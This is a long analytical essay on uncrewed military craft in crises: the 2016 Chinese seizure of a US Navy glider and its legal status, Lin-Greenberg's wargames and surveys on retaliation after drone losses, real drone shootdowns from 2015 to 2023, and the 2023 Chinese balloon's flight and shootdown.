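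Another basis for immunity avoids this problem. Under customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty, a state's public property is generally immune from other states' jurisdiction. Schmitt and Goddard think the United States was relying on this principle when it called its uncrewed systems "sovereign immune craft". They contrast this with the German navy's manual, under which an uncrewed system is immune to the extent that an immune ship controls it. The Bowditch was an immune ship, but the office in Mississippi also operated gliders, so the German test could have led to a dispute over who controlled this one. Schmitt and Goddard find the broader American position sound as long as the state owns the craft and uses it only for non-commercial purposes. The glider met both conditions.

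Even if Valencia is right about transportation, the glider would still be immune. He also asked whether the immunity extends to the United States, which hasn't ratified the convention, but an immunity based on custom doesn't depend on ratification. Even if the glider had no immunity, China could not claim it as abandoned property or salvage, because it was operating when the Chinese took it, as Cheng (2016) pointed out in *China’s Seizure of US Navy Drone Tests Trump*.

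### Philippine consent and Chinese jurisdiction

Valencia's better argument was that the glider was working in the Philippines' EEZ, so the United States needed Manila's consent if it was doing research. The Philippine defence secretary, Delfin Lorenzana, said he had not known the US Navy was using the glider (Jennings, 2016, *Philippines Takes Strides Toward Alliance With China*). He called the American and Chinese presence "unauthorized" and said both countries should ask permission. Harry Roque, a Philippine congressman and international lawyer, wanted Manila to protest to both.

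Article 258 applies the consent rules to "scientific research installation or equipment". It covers the glider only if the glider was research equipment, which was the point in dispute, so it doesn't settle the matter as Valencia thought it might. His stronger argument cited Sam Bateman, the former Australian commodore, who argued that the different kinds of survey overlap and that data from a military survey may have commercial value. A coastal state therefore has reason to care about data collected off its shores, whatever the collector's purpose. The United States now has a similar interest. Since September 2020 it has required advance consent for foreign research in its EEZ, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), by Cynthia Parmley and Pedrozo.

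Each side also accused the other of failing to show "due regard", the duty to respect other states' rights while exercising one's own. Kraska and Pedrozo thought China broke this duty by interfering with the glider. Valencia asked whether the Americans had broken it by deploying a possible hazard close to another ship. This complaint is weak because the Chinese ship had chosen to stay close by following the Bowditch.

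Any American breach of the consent rules would have wronged the Philippines, and it was for Manila to object. China could not enforce Philippine rights by taking the glider, and it had no plausible claim to the waters. The seizure took place well east of the nine-dash line. It was within 200 nautical miles of Scarborough Shoal, which China claims, but an international tribunal had ruled that July that the shoal is a rock with no EEZ. Ku added that even if the shoal had an EEZ and military surveillance could be banned there, China should have warned the Bowditch first and would still have had no right to seize an immune craft. He was less convincing when he denied that the glider was engaged in surveillance, since China also objects to military surveys.

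Chinese statements about the location were inconsistent. According to Lawfare, one defence ministry statement placed the matter "within Chinese waters", and a front-page editorial in the People's Daily called the area China's "jurisdictional waters". But the American Journal of International Law's note on the case, *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone*, found that none of the government's statements suggested jurisdiction over the site. The two accounts may differ because the ministry's phrase came from its general complaint about American surveillance. When a reporter asked whether the drone had been spying in Chinese waters, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, complained about American surveys in "waters facing China" and suggested asking the US military what the drone had been doing.

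### The safety argument

China lacked jurisdiction, so it needed a justification that would apply anywhere at sea, and safety of navigation was the obvious one. Ku, Kraska and Pedrozo do not respond to this explanation in their articles, which they wrote on 16 December, before the defence ministry offered it.

The concern had some basis. A small craft floating low in the water is hard to see, and Fan said it could hit the bow of a fast ship or damage a propeller. Cao Weidong, of the Chinese navy's research institute, said the inspection had found no explosives in the device. Fan also accused the US Navy of unprofessional behaviour for "losing" the glider, but the Americans had not lost it. It had surfaced on a pre-programmed instruction, as Heredia recounts, and the Bowditch was in sight and on the radio. If the Chinese officers were worried about a collision or a bomb, they could have asked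 the Americans what the object was and let them remove it.

The law that Chinese commentators cited doesn't support China's case much either. Liu Haiyang, a researcher at Nanjing University, said that China had met its duties under the law of the sea convention and the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Valencia, setting out China's case, cited Article 94 of the law of the sea convention, which requires a state to ensure safety at sea. But that duty applies to ships flying the state's own flag and gives the state no power over other countries' property. The safety convention requires a ship's master who meets a dangerous derelict to warn nearby ships and the authorities, but it doesn't entitle the master to keep the derelict. An object is also hardly a derelict if its owner has come to collect it.

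### What the manuals have said since

The US Navy has since strengthened its claim that uncrewed craft are immune. The 2022 *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, which the Navy publishes jointly with the Marine Corps and Coast Guard, states that the Navy's uncrewed systems are "in all cases" sovereign property and immune from foreign jurisdiction. They have a ship's navigational rights only when the United States flags them as ships, and the Handbook recognizes that some are not ships. On this view, a glider is immune whether or not it is a ship, which removes the main weakness in the 2016 argument. The Handbook also allows the Navy to designate an uncrewed craft as a warship if its commander and crew are under military discipline, even if they work remotely.

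Valencia (2022), in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, attacked these changes as an attempt to make international law unilaterally. He wrote that declaring a drone a warship does not necessarily make it one, and that Washington should negotiate the rules with Russia and China. He also warned that if enough coastal states banned military drones from their zones, the ban could become customary law. His objection to remote crews is reasonable, since Article 29 refers to a ship "manned by a crew", but it has little bearing on a survey glider, whose immunity doesn't depend on being a warship.

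The *Newport Manual*, a guide to the law of naval warfare published in 2023, supports the American view of warships. Its experts recognised that states may commission uncrewed warships with sovereign immunity, according to Defense One (2023). Kraska's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025) explains that, under the second edition, an officer and crew ashore or on another ship may command and man even a vessel that operates independently of human decisions. The edition treats the expendable explosive boats used by Russia and Ukraine as weapons, not warships.

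The Newport Manual gives the American position little independent support. Kraska and Pedrozo helped to write it, and Pedrozo also worked on the Handbook. Its other authors came from Australia, Britain, Germany, India and Japan, and none came from China. A separate group of experts has been updating the older *San Remo Manual* and held another meeting in September 2025, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual update process launched at the Institute*. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German law professor who left the San Remo group and joined the Newport one, reports in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* that the idea of uncrewed warships met "considerable opposition" in the San Remo group. He argues that Article 29 is about military discipline. The rule goes back to the 1856 ban on privateering, under which governments stopped licensing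 private ships to attack their enemies, and was meant to keep such fighting in the hands of disciplined navies. The history supports him, but he still has to explain why the drafters mentioned a crew.

Legal opinion since 2016 has therefore moved towards immunity for uncrewed government craft, though there is still disagreement about which of them qualify as ships or warships. The manuals are influential, but they are not treaties and do not bind China.

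### How the uncertainty affected the outcome

In *China’s seizure of underwater US drone and implications* (2016), the legal scholar Jerome Cohen took China's "feeble and vague" justification and quick return of the glider as signs that Beijing knew its legal position was poor. This seems likely, although the glider's low value would also help explain the quick return. China never publicly argued that the glider lacked immunity. By calling it an unidentified device, officials avoided saying whether it was a ship, whose waters it was in or what rights the United States had over it. Because the glider was small and uncrewed and had no agreed legal category, that account was just plausible enough to save face. The Institute for Maritime and Ocean Affairs' *China Creates Version of US Drone Seizure to Maintain the Status Quo* likewise concludes from China's handling of the incident that Beijing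 was not trying to provoke a crisis.

Because China returned the glider without discussing its status, the two governments never had to settle their legal dispute. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, called on China to explain the legal basis for its actions, and a week after the seizure Lawfare wrote that it was still unclear whether Chinese officials had one. Kraska and Pedrozo wanted Washington to warn that it would treat further interference as a hostile act and might respond in self-defence. The Pentagon promised only to raise the matter in talks. Valencia proposed that the two countries negotiate voluntary guidelines on drones.

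Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, argues that gaps in maritime law let states use uncrewed craft against rivals with little legal risk, and that this could lead to unpredictable escalation. In 2016, the uncertainty benefited the state that seized the craft, not the one that deployed it. Some Chinese officers already regarded the seizure as a model for the next one, while the American Handbook now treats such craft as immune in all cases. The two navies could therefore approach another seizure with incompatible instructions.

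## Whether losing an uncrewed craft leads to milder retaliation: evidence from 2015 to 2023

The United States protested the seizure of its glider in 2016 but made no show of force, and at least one analyst attributed this partly to the glider having no crew. A single incident can't show whether he was right. Lin-Greenberg calls this idea remote-controlled restraint and has tested it with wargames and surveys. He expects that in a crisis short of war, a state that loses a drone to a rival's attack will retaliate less than if it had lost a crewed craft on the same mission.

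Lin-Greenberg gives two reasons to expect milder retaliation when a government loses an uncrewed craft. First, governments retaliate partly to prevent the next attack, and they tend to match their response to the harm they have suffered. A government that has lost only a machine has suffered less harm and has less need to degrade the rival's forces. Second, governments retaliate partly out of anger, which makes people want to punish and more willing to take risks to do it. The loss of a machine provokes less anger than the death or capture of a crew. He also expects leaders to worry less about looking weak, because the public would be less likely to demand a tough response.

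The hypothesis is that losing a drone leads to a milder response than losing a crewed aircraft, so some response to a lost drone is consistent with it. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, and that this could happen sooner if a state has few drones to spare.

### Seven wargames

*Game of Drones* (2019) describes wargames that Lin-Greenberg ran in autumn 2017 at Harvard University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory with 28 people who had military experience. He assigned them at random to seven teams of three to five. Each team played a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

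The scenario involved two invented countries. Dakastan, an American ally, has a border dispute with Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a small crewed plane, and that its crew of four had died. Everything else was the same. Note-takers recorded the discussions and interviewed the teams afterwards.

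None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. One moved later flights farther from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the shootdown. Another threatened sanctions unless Katunia withdrew its anti-aircraft weapons, and planned to escort future drones with fighters. A third combined a diplomatic protest with a higher alert level and another reconnaissance flight, and the last planned a show of force near the disputed region. All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft planned strikes, and two of them would also have sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

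If the same three teams would have proposed strikes whatever the type of aircraft, the chance of all three being in the crewed games would have been 1 in 35. But according to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), one of those teams planned to strike only if Katunian forces interfered with its recovery mission. If that plan doesn't count as retaliation, the chance rises to 1 in 7. One of the drone teams had also agreed to destroy the missile site before it settled on the show of force. The games therefore support the hypothesis, but the result would have been much weaker if one or two teams had decided differently. Lin-Greenberg says that seven games are too few for statistical inference and values them mainly for the discussions.

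Those discussions support his explanation about preventing future attacks better than his explanation about anger. All three crewed-aircraft teams wanted to reduce Katunia's ability to attack again, and no drone team did. A member of one drone team called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and another player asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" Two of the crewed-aircraft teams talked about punishing Katunia, and an Army colonel said that "the gloves are off", but most of the argument was about deterrence and risk. The prediction about reputation failed, because three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak, compared with two of the three that lost a crew. The drone teams wanted to respond to the loss, but thought that diplomacy and a display of strength would be enough.

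The players ranged from enlisted soldiers up to the rank of colonel, and more were junior than senior, although Vercesi's *The Remote Revolution* (2026), an account of one of Lin-Greenberg's talks, calls them senior officers. They were advising a commander and did not have to answer to voters. Each game ended with the team's first plan, and nobody played the rival, Katunia. The games could show how Americans might respond to a shootdown, but not whether Katunia would then hit back, which is how a crisis usually escalates.

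The games also varied more than one thing at a time. All four people aboard the crewed aircraft died, and the plane cost about $17 million, while the drone cost about $4 million. Price probably mattered little, since the teams that lost a crew never mentioned it. But it is unclear how much of the difference in response came from the aircraft having a crew and how much came from the four deaths.

### Surveys of officers and the public

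In a survey experiment, Lin-Greenberg told 158 US military officers that a rival had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and varied whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, was captured or escaped. The officers chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of the drone, even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had survived.

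The dissertation gives detailed figures for an earlier sample of 78 officers and for 1,609 members of the American public. In both surveys the aircraft, either a U-2 spy plane or a Global Hawk (a large reconnaissance drone), was in international airspace. The table shows how many people chose a military response (a show of force or an airstrike) against a militarily strong rival.

| What the rival shot down | Officers: any military response | Officers: airstrike | Public: any military response | Public: airstrike |
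|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, pilot died | 81% | 57% | 48% | 23% |
| U-2, pilot in enemy hands | 68% | 26% | 48% | 19% |
| U-2, US forces rescued the pilot | 53% | 32% | 34% | 15% |
| Global Hawk drone | 37% | 21% | 16% | 6% |

Each group of officers had only about 20 people, so the difference between the drone and the rescued pilot, seven officers against ten, could easily be chance. Among the public, with about 200 people in each group, the same difference is too large to be chance. So people seem to regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious even if everyone survives. Lin-Greenberg suggests that such an attack shows the rival is willing to kill, and that the pilot's survival looks like luck.

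A fifth of the officers would still have bombed the missile site over the loss of a drone. One lieutenant colonel wrote that whether the aircraft had a pilot "should be immaterial to the policy response". When officers explained their choices, 65% of those who had read about a dead pilot mentioned American resolve or interests, compared with 42% in each of the groups that had read about a captured pilot, a rescued pilot or a drone. As in the wargames, the absence of a crew led people to choose milder responses, but they still worried about looking weak.

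*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports a separate experiment from 2016. Participants imagined that a rival had shot down one of their country's aircraft over disputed territory, then said whether they would approve of shooting down the rival's next military plane there, crewed or uncrewed. In a sample of 259 Americans, 64% approved if the lost aircraft had a crew and 23% if it was a drone. Across the experiment's samples, people who had served in the military were more willing than others to escalate over a drone, but no more willing over a crewed aircraft. The difference between drones and crewed aircraft may therefore be smaller among the people who advise on retaliation than among the public.

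### Losses of real drones

The closest real-world comparison comes from Turkey's border with Syria. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Moscow denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. The next month Turkish fighters shot down a Russian attack jet, and its pilot died. Lin-Greenberg recounts that Russian forces then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and bombed a Turkish supply convoy. Russia also sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, stopped its tourists from travelling to Turkey and imposed sanctions.

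The contrast is striking because the two incidents involved the same governments and were only weeks apart. The pilot's death is probably the main reason for it, but there are others. The jet was the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in six weeks, and Moscow might have responded more strongly to a second loss of any kind. Russia could also deny owning the drone, but not the jet once the world knew about its crew. Some of the bombing is hard to count as retaliation, because Russia had been attacking Syrian rebels since September. Even after losing a pilot, Russia did not strike Turkey itself.

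In June 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Washington said the drone was in international airspace, but Tehran said it was in Iran's. President Trump told reporters that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". He still approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said he had learned that about 150 people would probably die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

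Lin-Greenberg counts this as restraint, and Trump's explanation fits the hypothesis well, since 150 Iranian deaths were hard to justify when no Americans had died. But Trump was also reluctant to start another war in the Middle East, and might have looked for a reason to stop in any case. He had also initially approved an attack on Iran over the loss of an uncrewed Global Hawk, at a time when Washington was already blaming Iran for attacks on oil tankers and for helping to shoot down another American drone over Yemen. That approval is consistent with the idea that small provocations can add up. Six months later, when a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, the United States did carry out airstrikes within days, against the Iranian-backed militia it held responsible.

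Iran's seizures of American sea drones in 2022 resembled the glider incident more closely. In late August an Iranian ship began towing a Saildrone, a small uncrewed sailing craft with cameras and sensors, in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians let the craft go after about four hours. Days later an Iranian warship seized two more in the Red Sea and returned them the next day with American destroyers nearby. Iranian state media said the navy had removed the craft because they endangered shipping, much as China had said in 2016. The United States did not use force in either incident.

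The absence of a crew only partly explains why the United States did not retaliate. In January 2016 Iran detained ten American sailors whose two boats had drifted into its waters, and released them after about 15 hours. The United States did not retaliate then either. In all these seizures Iran returned what it had taken before Washington had to decide on a stronger response, so they show little about what the United States would have done if Iran had kept the drones.

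On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one of them hit its propeller, so its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, released the drone's video and continued its flights, and the two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. This response was mild, but so was Britain's response to a more dangerous incident nearby in September 2022, when a Russian fighter released a missile close to a crewed British reconnaissance aircraft. Britain accepted Russia's explanation of a technical fault, paused its patrols and then resumed them with fighter escorts. Nobody died in the British incident, but the two responses suggest that both governments wanted above all to avoid a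 war with Russia, whether or not the aircraft had a crew.

These cases are consistent with remote-controlled restraint, but only the Turkish one is close to a fair test. Governments have also held back after losing crews. After North Korea shot down the American EC-121 in 1969, the United States mobilised a large force. Lin-Greenberg cites this as an example of escalation, but Nixon never ordered a strike. Kennedy didn't order one either when Soviet officers shot down a U-2 over Cuba during the missile crisis of 1962, although he was ready to if it happened again. In the wargames, every team that lost a crew planned some kind of strike, which may exaggerate how often leaders retaliate in this way.

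### Moral hazard and the number of incidents

Governments may lose more drones if each loss matters less. Lin-Greenberg also tested how people treat an intruding aircraft. He told the 78 officers that an aircraft was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East for the sixth time in a week and was not answering the radio. 51% would have shot it down when it was an Iranian-made drone, compared with 10% when it was a crewed Su-25 attack jet. Among 303 members of the American public, the figures were 36% and 9%.

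Wargame teams facing a similar intruder showed part of the reason. Players who faced a crewed jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, had a broken radio or wanted to defect, and most of their plans gave the pilot several chances to leave. Players who faced a drone were quicker to assume it was hostile, and one called the flight a "unilateral attack" moments after reading the scenario. A fighter pilot on one drone team pointed out that warning shots were of little use with nobody aboard to see them, so that team went straight from interception to shootdown. When an intruder has no crew, a commander has fewer ways to warn it off and less reason to look for an innocent explanation. This is worrying because an uncrewed craft may have malfunctioned or lost contact with its operators.

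Governments seem to behave similarly. In June 2017 Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace, although it had not fired on crewed Iranian aircraft that had crossed the border earlier. Iran said nothing publicly about the loss. After the Global Hawk shootdown, an Iranian commander said that an American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby, and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. If this is true, Iran picked the drone because it had no crew, and might not have attacked at all if only the crewed aircraft had been there.

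States also send drones where they would hesitate to send people. In the CNAS survey, 52% of Americans would have sent drones to a disputed area where each had an even chance of being shot down, while about 42% would have sent crewed aircraft. A critic could argue that drone losses don't escalate because governments use drones only for less important missions. Lin-Greenberg replies that the United States and China fly drones near their strongest rivals and over contested territory. This shows that drones fly in dangerous places, but not that their missions are as important as those of crewed aircraft.

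Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann accept in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that losing a drone need not lead to escalation, but they warn that unclear policies on drone operations could cause "mutual misunderstandings". If a government has never said how it will respond to the loss of a drone, its rival has to guess, and may guess wrongly if an earlier attack went unpunished. In 2019, the United States prepared to strike Iran for shooting down a drone, then called off the strike. Fuhrmann also says, in CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, that drones watching a contested border could reduce uncertainty about an adversary's movements, and so promote peace to some degree. They can do this only if the adversary leaves them alone.

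Milder retaliation for each loss could therefore go together with more retaliation overall. Among the officers, 51% would shoot down an intruding drone and 37% would respond to such a loss with force, and multiplying these shares gives a rough figure of 19%. For a crewed aircraft whose pilot is killed, the shares are 10% and 81%, which give about 8%. On these figures, a drone flight is more likely than a crewed one to end in a military response, because the officers are much more willing to shoot down a drone. The CNAS figures for the American public suggest the opposite. In those figures, 72% would shoot down a rival's drone and 45% a crewed aircraft, and multiplying these by the shares willing to escalate gives about 17% for drones and 29% for crewed aircraft.

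This treats approval in a survey as if it were the chance of an event, and combines questions about different situations, so neither result is a forecast. But it shows that we can't tell from the experiments whether using drones makes a military clash more or less likely, because that depends on how much more willing people are to shoot, and the surveys differ widely on this.

In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg now gives equal prominence to two effects. He argues that drones make leaders more willing to use force, which he calls moral hazard, but that incidents involving drones are less likely to grow into wider conflicts, which he calls escalation control. Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, quotes the book's summary of the result as "more but milder conflicts". Lin-Greenberg describes drones as adding new rungs to the "escalation ladder",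 the range of steps between doing nothing and going to war. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and allows that leaders could use drones against targets that would bring a major response. New Books Network's introduction to an interview with him, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, goes further than he does, claiming that his findings "prove conclusively" that drones are less destabilising than people think.

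Drones may still make governments more willing to go to war. Schleusener presents Azerbaijan's heavy use of drones in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war as an example of how they widen a government's options, in this case to include full-scale war, while limiting its political exposure. The political scientist Jason Lyall argued that year that cheap drones make it easier to escalate frozen conflicts. Lin-Greenberg's evidence doesn't contradict him, since it mostly concerns what happens after one side loses a drone, not the decision to start fighting.

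### Other publics and other settings

Most of this evidence comes from Americans. CNAS put the same questions to 263 people in India, who were much readier than the Americans to escalate over a lost drone. The Indian respondents' answers about drones and crewed aircraft differed by no more than chance could explain, both on escalating and on shooting down an intruder. CNAS suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir may have made Indians more used to clashes over territory. The respondents were recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and don't represent the country. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the Chinese public would react as Americans do, especially over islands and waters that China regards as its own.

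Research on Chinese opinion has mostly looked at provocations in general rather than lost drones. Weiss's *Public Opinion and Escalation in the East and South China Sea* uses a survey that was under way when US warships patrolled the South China Sea in October 2015 and January 2016. Public approval of the Chinese government dipped after each patrol, although nobody had died and China had lost nothing. A foreign military presence was apparently enough to hurt the government's standing, so the absence of casualties may protect Chinese leaders less than the American experiments suggest.

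Leaders can add to this pressure themselves. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses two survey experiments in China and a study of a real event to argue that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A government that has lost a drone can avoid this by saying little, as Moscow did in October 2015 and Tehran in 2017. It can't do so if the other side has announced the shootdown and people around the world have watched it.

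Across five surveys, Weiss found that Chinese attitudes to foreign policy were more hawkish than dovish, especially among elites and frequent internet users. China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* describes a more recent survey in which about 73% of respondents regarded the United States as a threat. But hostility to a country does not necessarily mean support for using force against it. China Focus' *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* reports that people placed diplomatic protest at or near the top of the list when asked how China should respond to further militarisation in Japan and South Korea. Weiss and Allan Dafoe had also found earlier that tough words can win approval in China without military action.

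In a 2015 survey experiment about an imagined conflict with Japan, Quek and Johnston tested ways to make it easier for Chinese leaders to back down. *Can China Back Down?* suggests that leaders could calm the public by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepting United Nations mediation or pointing to the harm a conflict would do to China's development. A government that wanted to end a crisis could use any of these whether or not the craft it lost had a crew.

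The drone experiments also did not test the setting of the 2023 balloon incident, with a foreign craft over the respondents' own cities. In Lin-Greenberg's games the lost aircraft was flying over an ally with permission, and in his surveys it was in international airspace, so the rival was plainly in the wrong. The intruding aircraft he described was approaching a base abroad, and the CNAS scenarios took place over disputed territory. Lin-Greenberg notes that attacks on a homeland may provoke hatred as well as anger, and says he studied anger because his scenario involved deployed aircraft. An intrusion is less serious than an attack, but people who can see a foreign craft above their own homes may care much less about whether anyone is aboard.

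## 28 January to 4 February 2023: the balloon's flight and the decision to shoot it down

A Chinese balloon entered American airspace off Alaska on 28 January 2023 and drifted for a week before a US fighter shot it down near South Carolina. People could see it above their homes. Both governments said it was Chinese and uncrewed, but they disagreed about its purpose. American officials revised their account of the flight several times that year.

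### The balloon and its route

The balloon was about 200 feet tall; a typical weather balloon is about 20 feet wide. General Glen VanHerck, who led NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for aircraft approaching North America, estimated that the equipment hanging beneath it was about the size of a regional jet and weighed over 2,000 pounds. *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (Erickson, 2023) reproduces the briefing in which he gave these estimates. Solar panels supplied the power.

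The Chinese balloon flew at about 60,000 feet, well above airliners. It was a superpressure balloon, whose sealed envelope keeps nearly the same volume at any temperature. Such a balloon stays close to one height and can fly for weeks. An ordinary balloon swells and climbs when the sun warms its gas, then sinks at night, and it soon runs out of the gas and ballast it must release to correct its height.

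The balloon had propellers and a rudder, but the White House spokesman John Kirby called the high-altitude wind its "most important navigational vector", according to Good Morning America. Operators can also steer a balloon by raising or lowering it to where the wind blows in another direction. Rodger Farley, a retired NASA engineer, has said that winter winds may vary too little for this to work. The balloon was therefore partly adrift and partly remotely piloted, and there is no public evidence that its software chose where to go.

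American agencies watched the balloon take off from Hainan and tracked it for nearly a week before it reached Alaska, according to The Washington Post's *US tracked China spy balloon from launch on Hainan Island* (2023). Satellite images that analysts examined later show it near Hainan as early as 15 January, so the first part of the flight may have lasted almost two weeks. In the newspaper's computer model, the balloon drifted due east, probably between Taiwan and the Philippines. American officials said this course would have taken it over Guam, a US territory with large military bases. The model shows it speeding up and veering north around 24 January, about 1,000 miles south of Japan, probably because a severe cold front had pushed the jet stream out of its usual path.

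The balloon crossed the Aleutian Islands and Alaska, entered Canada on 30 January and reached northern Idaho on 31 January. It was over Montana on 1 February, near Kansas City on the 3rd and over the Carolinas on the 4th. It averaged a little over 20 miles per hour from Idaho to the Atlantic, slow enough for the public to follow its progress.

### From detection to the missile

VanHerck said he had good indications from the beginning that this was a surveillance balloon. But he judged that it posed no physical threat and saw no "hostile act or hostile intent", so he could not take immediate action. Lieutenant General Douglas Sims of the Joint Staff told senators at a hearing on 9 February that the military could have shot it down at any point "in defense of our citizens" (Senate Appropriations Committee, *The People's Republic of China's High Altitude Surveillance Efforts*, 2023). The two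 statements are compatible if VanHerck had authority to fire only when the balloon threatened people, and not merely because it had entered American airspace.

Fox News, citing NBC, describes a phone call between VanHerck and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on 27 January, the day before the official detection date. Until the public noticed the balloon, the administration hoped to keep the flight quiet, study the balloon and let it pass, partly because Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due in Beijing within days, on the first visit by a secretary of state since 2018.

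Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defence, told the senators that President Biden learned of the balloon on 31 January and asked for options to shoot it down. On Wednesday 1 February he authorised the military to do so as soon as it could without undue risk to people below, according to the Pentagon's account by Garamone (2023), *F-22 Safely Shoots Down Chinese Spy Balloon Off South Carolina Coast*. Baldor (2023), in *US downs Chinese balloon, a flashpoint in US-China tensions*, reports that Biden wanted it brought down that day but was advised to wait until it was over water. Dalton dated his approval to Friday 3 February, but she was probably describing his later approval of a detailed plan that covered the aircraft and the recovery ships.

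Also on 1 February, the State Department summoned Zhu Haiquan, a senior Chinese diplomat, to tell China to remove the balloon and warn that the United States might act against it. Fox News reported that, according to an internal record, Blinken told a Chinese diplomat that publicity could have "profound implications for our relationship", and that the balloon could complicate his trip if the matter dragged on. Officials of the later Trump administration, who had a political interest in making their predecessors look secretive, described these records. But a former Biden official confirmed the summons, and the account fits the timing of Blinken's visit.

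The attempt at quiet diplomacy lasted about a day. The airport at Billings, Montana, halted flights on 1 February while officials considered shooting the balloon down, and a local man, Chase Doak, photographed it from his driveway. On 2 February the Pentagon announced that it was tracking a Chinese surveillance balloon. A defence official told reporters that the military had decided not to shoot because of the danger to people below (Fortune, 2023). Blinken postponed his trip on 3 February. Officials did not reveal that Biden had authorised the shoot-down until 4 February, after the balloon was down.

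This order of events makes it hard to know how much publicity influenced the decision. Biden asked for options the day before Doak took his pictures, which suggests that he was already considering force. But if officials had meant to let the balloon pass, something changed their minds between 28 January and 1 February. Sims said it was because the balloon was now heading for sensitive sites in the upper Midwest. That is plausible, although all the testimony about the earlier deliberations came after the public had demanded a shootdown.

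On the afternoon of 4 February, an F-22 fighter at 58,000 feet fired one Sidewinder missile, which hit the balloon about six nautical miles off the coast. VanHerck said planners had preferred the Sidewinder to a longer-range missile because its smaller warhead was safer. The wreckage sank in 47 feet of water.

### What the alternatives would have cost

The military could have shot the balloon down near Alaska, before it reached the missile fields of Montana. Dalton told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the wreckage would have been very hard to recover there. More than six nautical miles off the Aleutians, the seabed drops quickly from about 150 feet to over 18,000 feet, the water is close to freezing, and ice covers the northern Bering Sea. Analysts would also have lost the chance to watch the balloon in flight. But few people would have seen the shot, and the two governments might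 have kept it quiet, as they did with the drone that came down on Hainan in 1970.

Sims said that planners rated the danger to people on the ground from a shot over land as "moderate to significant" and the danger of Chinese intelligence collection as "low to moderate". He described a possible debris area of 20 miles by 20. At Montana's average density of about seven people per square mile, that area would hold roughly 3,000 people, though the debris would miss nearly all of them. When the balloon was shot down, most of the heavy wreckage landed in a square about 1,500 metres across. An area that size in Montana would hold six or seven people on average, so the danger over sparsely populated land looks smaller in hindsight. But VanHerck had no data on how his missiles would perform against such a balloon, and NASA estimated that debris could travel six or seven miles.

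One senator asked whether the Air Force could have forced the balloon down intact. Sims replied that the Air Force had no suitable weapon and could not have controlled where a damaged balloon went.

Letting the balloon leave would have avoided these dangers and, if the public had never found out about it, might have saved Blinken's visit. Once the public knew, letting it leave would have looked like accepting the intrusion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What China's Surveillance Balloon Says About U.S.-China Relations* argues that calls in Congress to shoot it down immediately left Biden "little decision space". It supports the shootdown but considers the postponed visit a serious loss, because Blinken could have used it to discuss how to manage such incidents.

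Waiting until the balloon was over the Atlantic meant leaving it over the country for three more days. The military limited what the balloon could collect by encrypting communications and covering some equipment. It also studied the balloon from U-2 spy planes, under special authority to collect intelligence inside the United States, and could expect to recover the payload from shallow water. Because the estimated intelligence risk was low, waiting was reasonable. The main harm was diplomatic, since the balloon stayed in the news and Blinken did not make his planned trip to China.

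### How the missing crew mattered

The balloon had no crew, so officials considered only the safety of people on the ground. With a Chinese crew aboard, Biden would have had to weigh killing them against tolerating the flight, and any survivors would have become prisoners. The historian John Delury told Jakes (2023), in *Straying off Course*, that the 2001 collision was "much more charged" because a pilot had died. If the United States could bring the balloon down safely, he said, the parallel with 2001 would be a hostage negotiation over the equipment. Shooting the balloon down was an easier choice without a crew aboard, as Lin-Greenberg's surveys on intruding aircraft would predict.

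With no crew aboard, there were also fewer ways to warn the balloon off, as in the wargames. Its operators were in China and could not have turned it against the wind even if they had wanted to comply.

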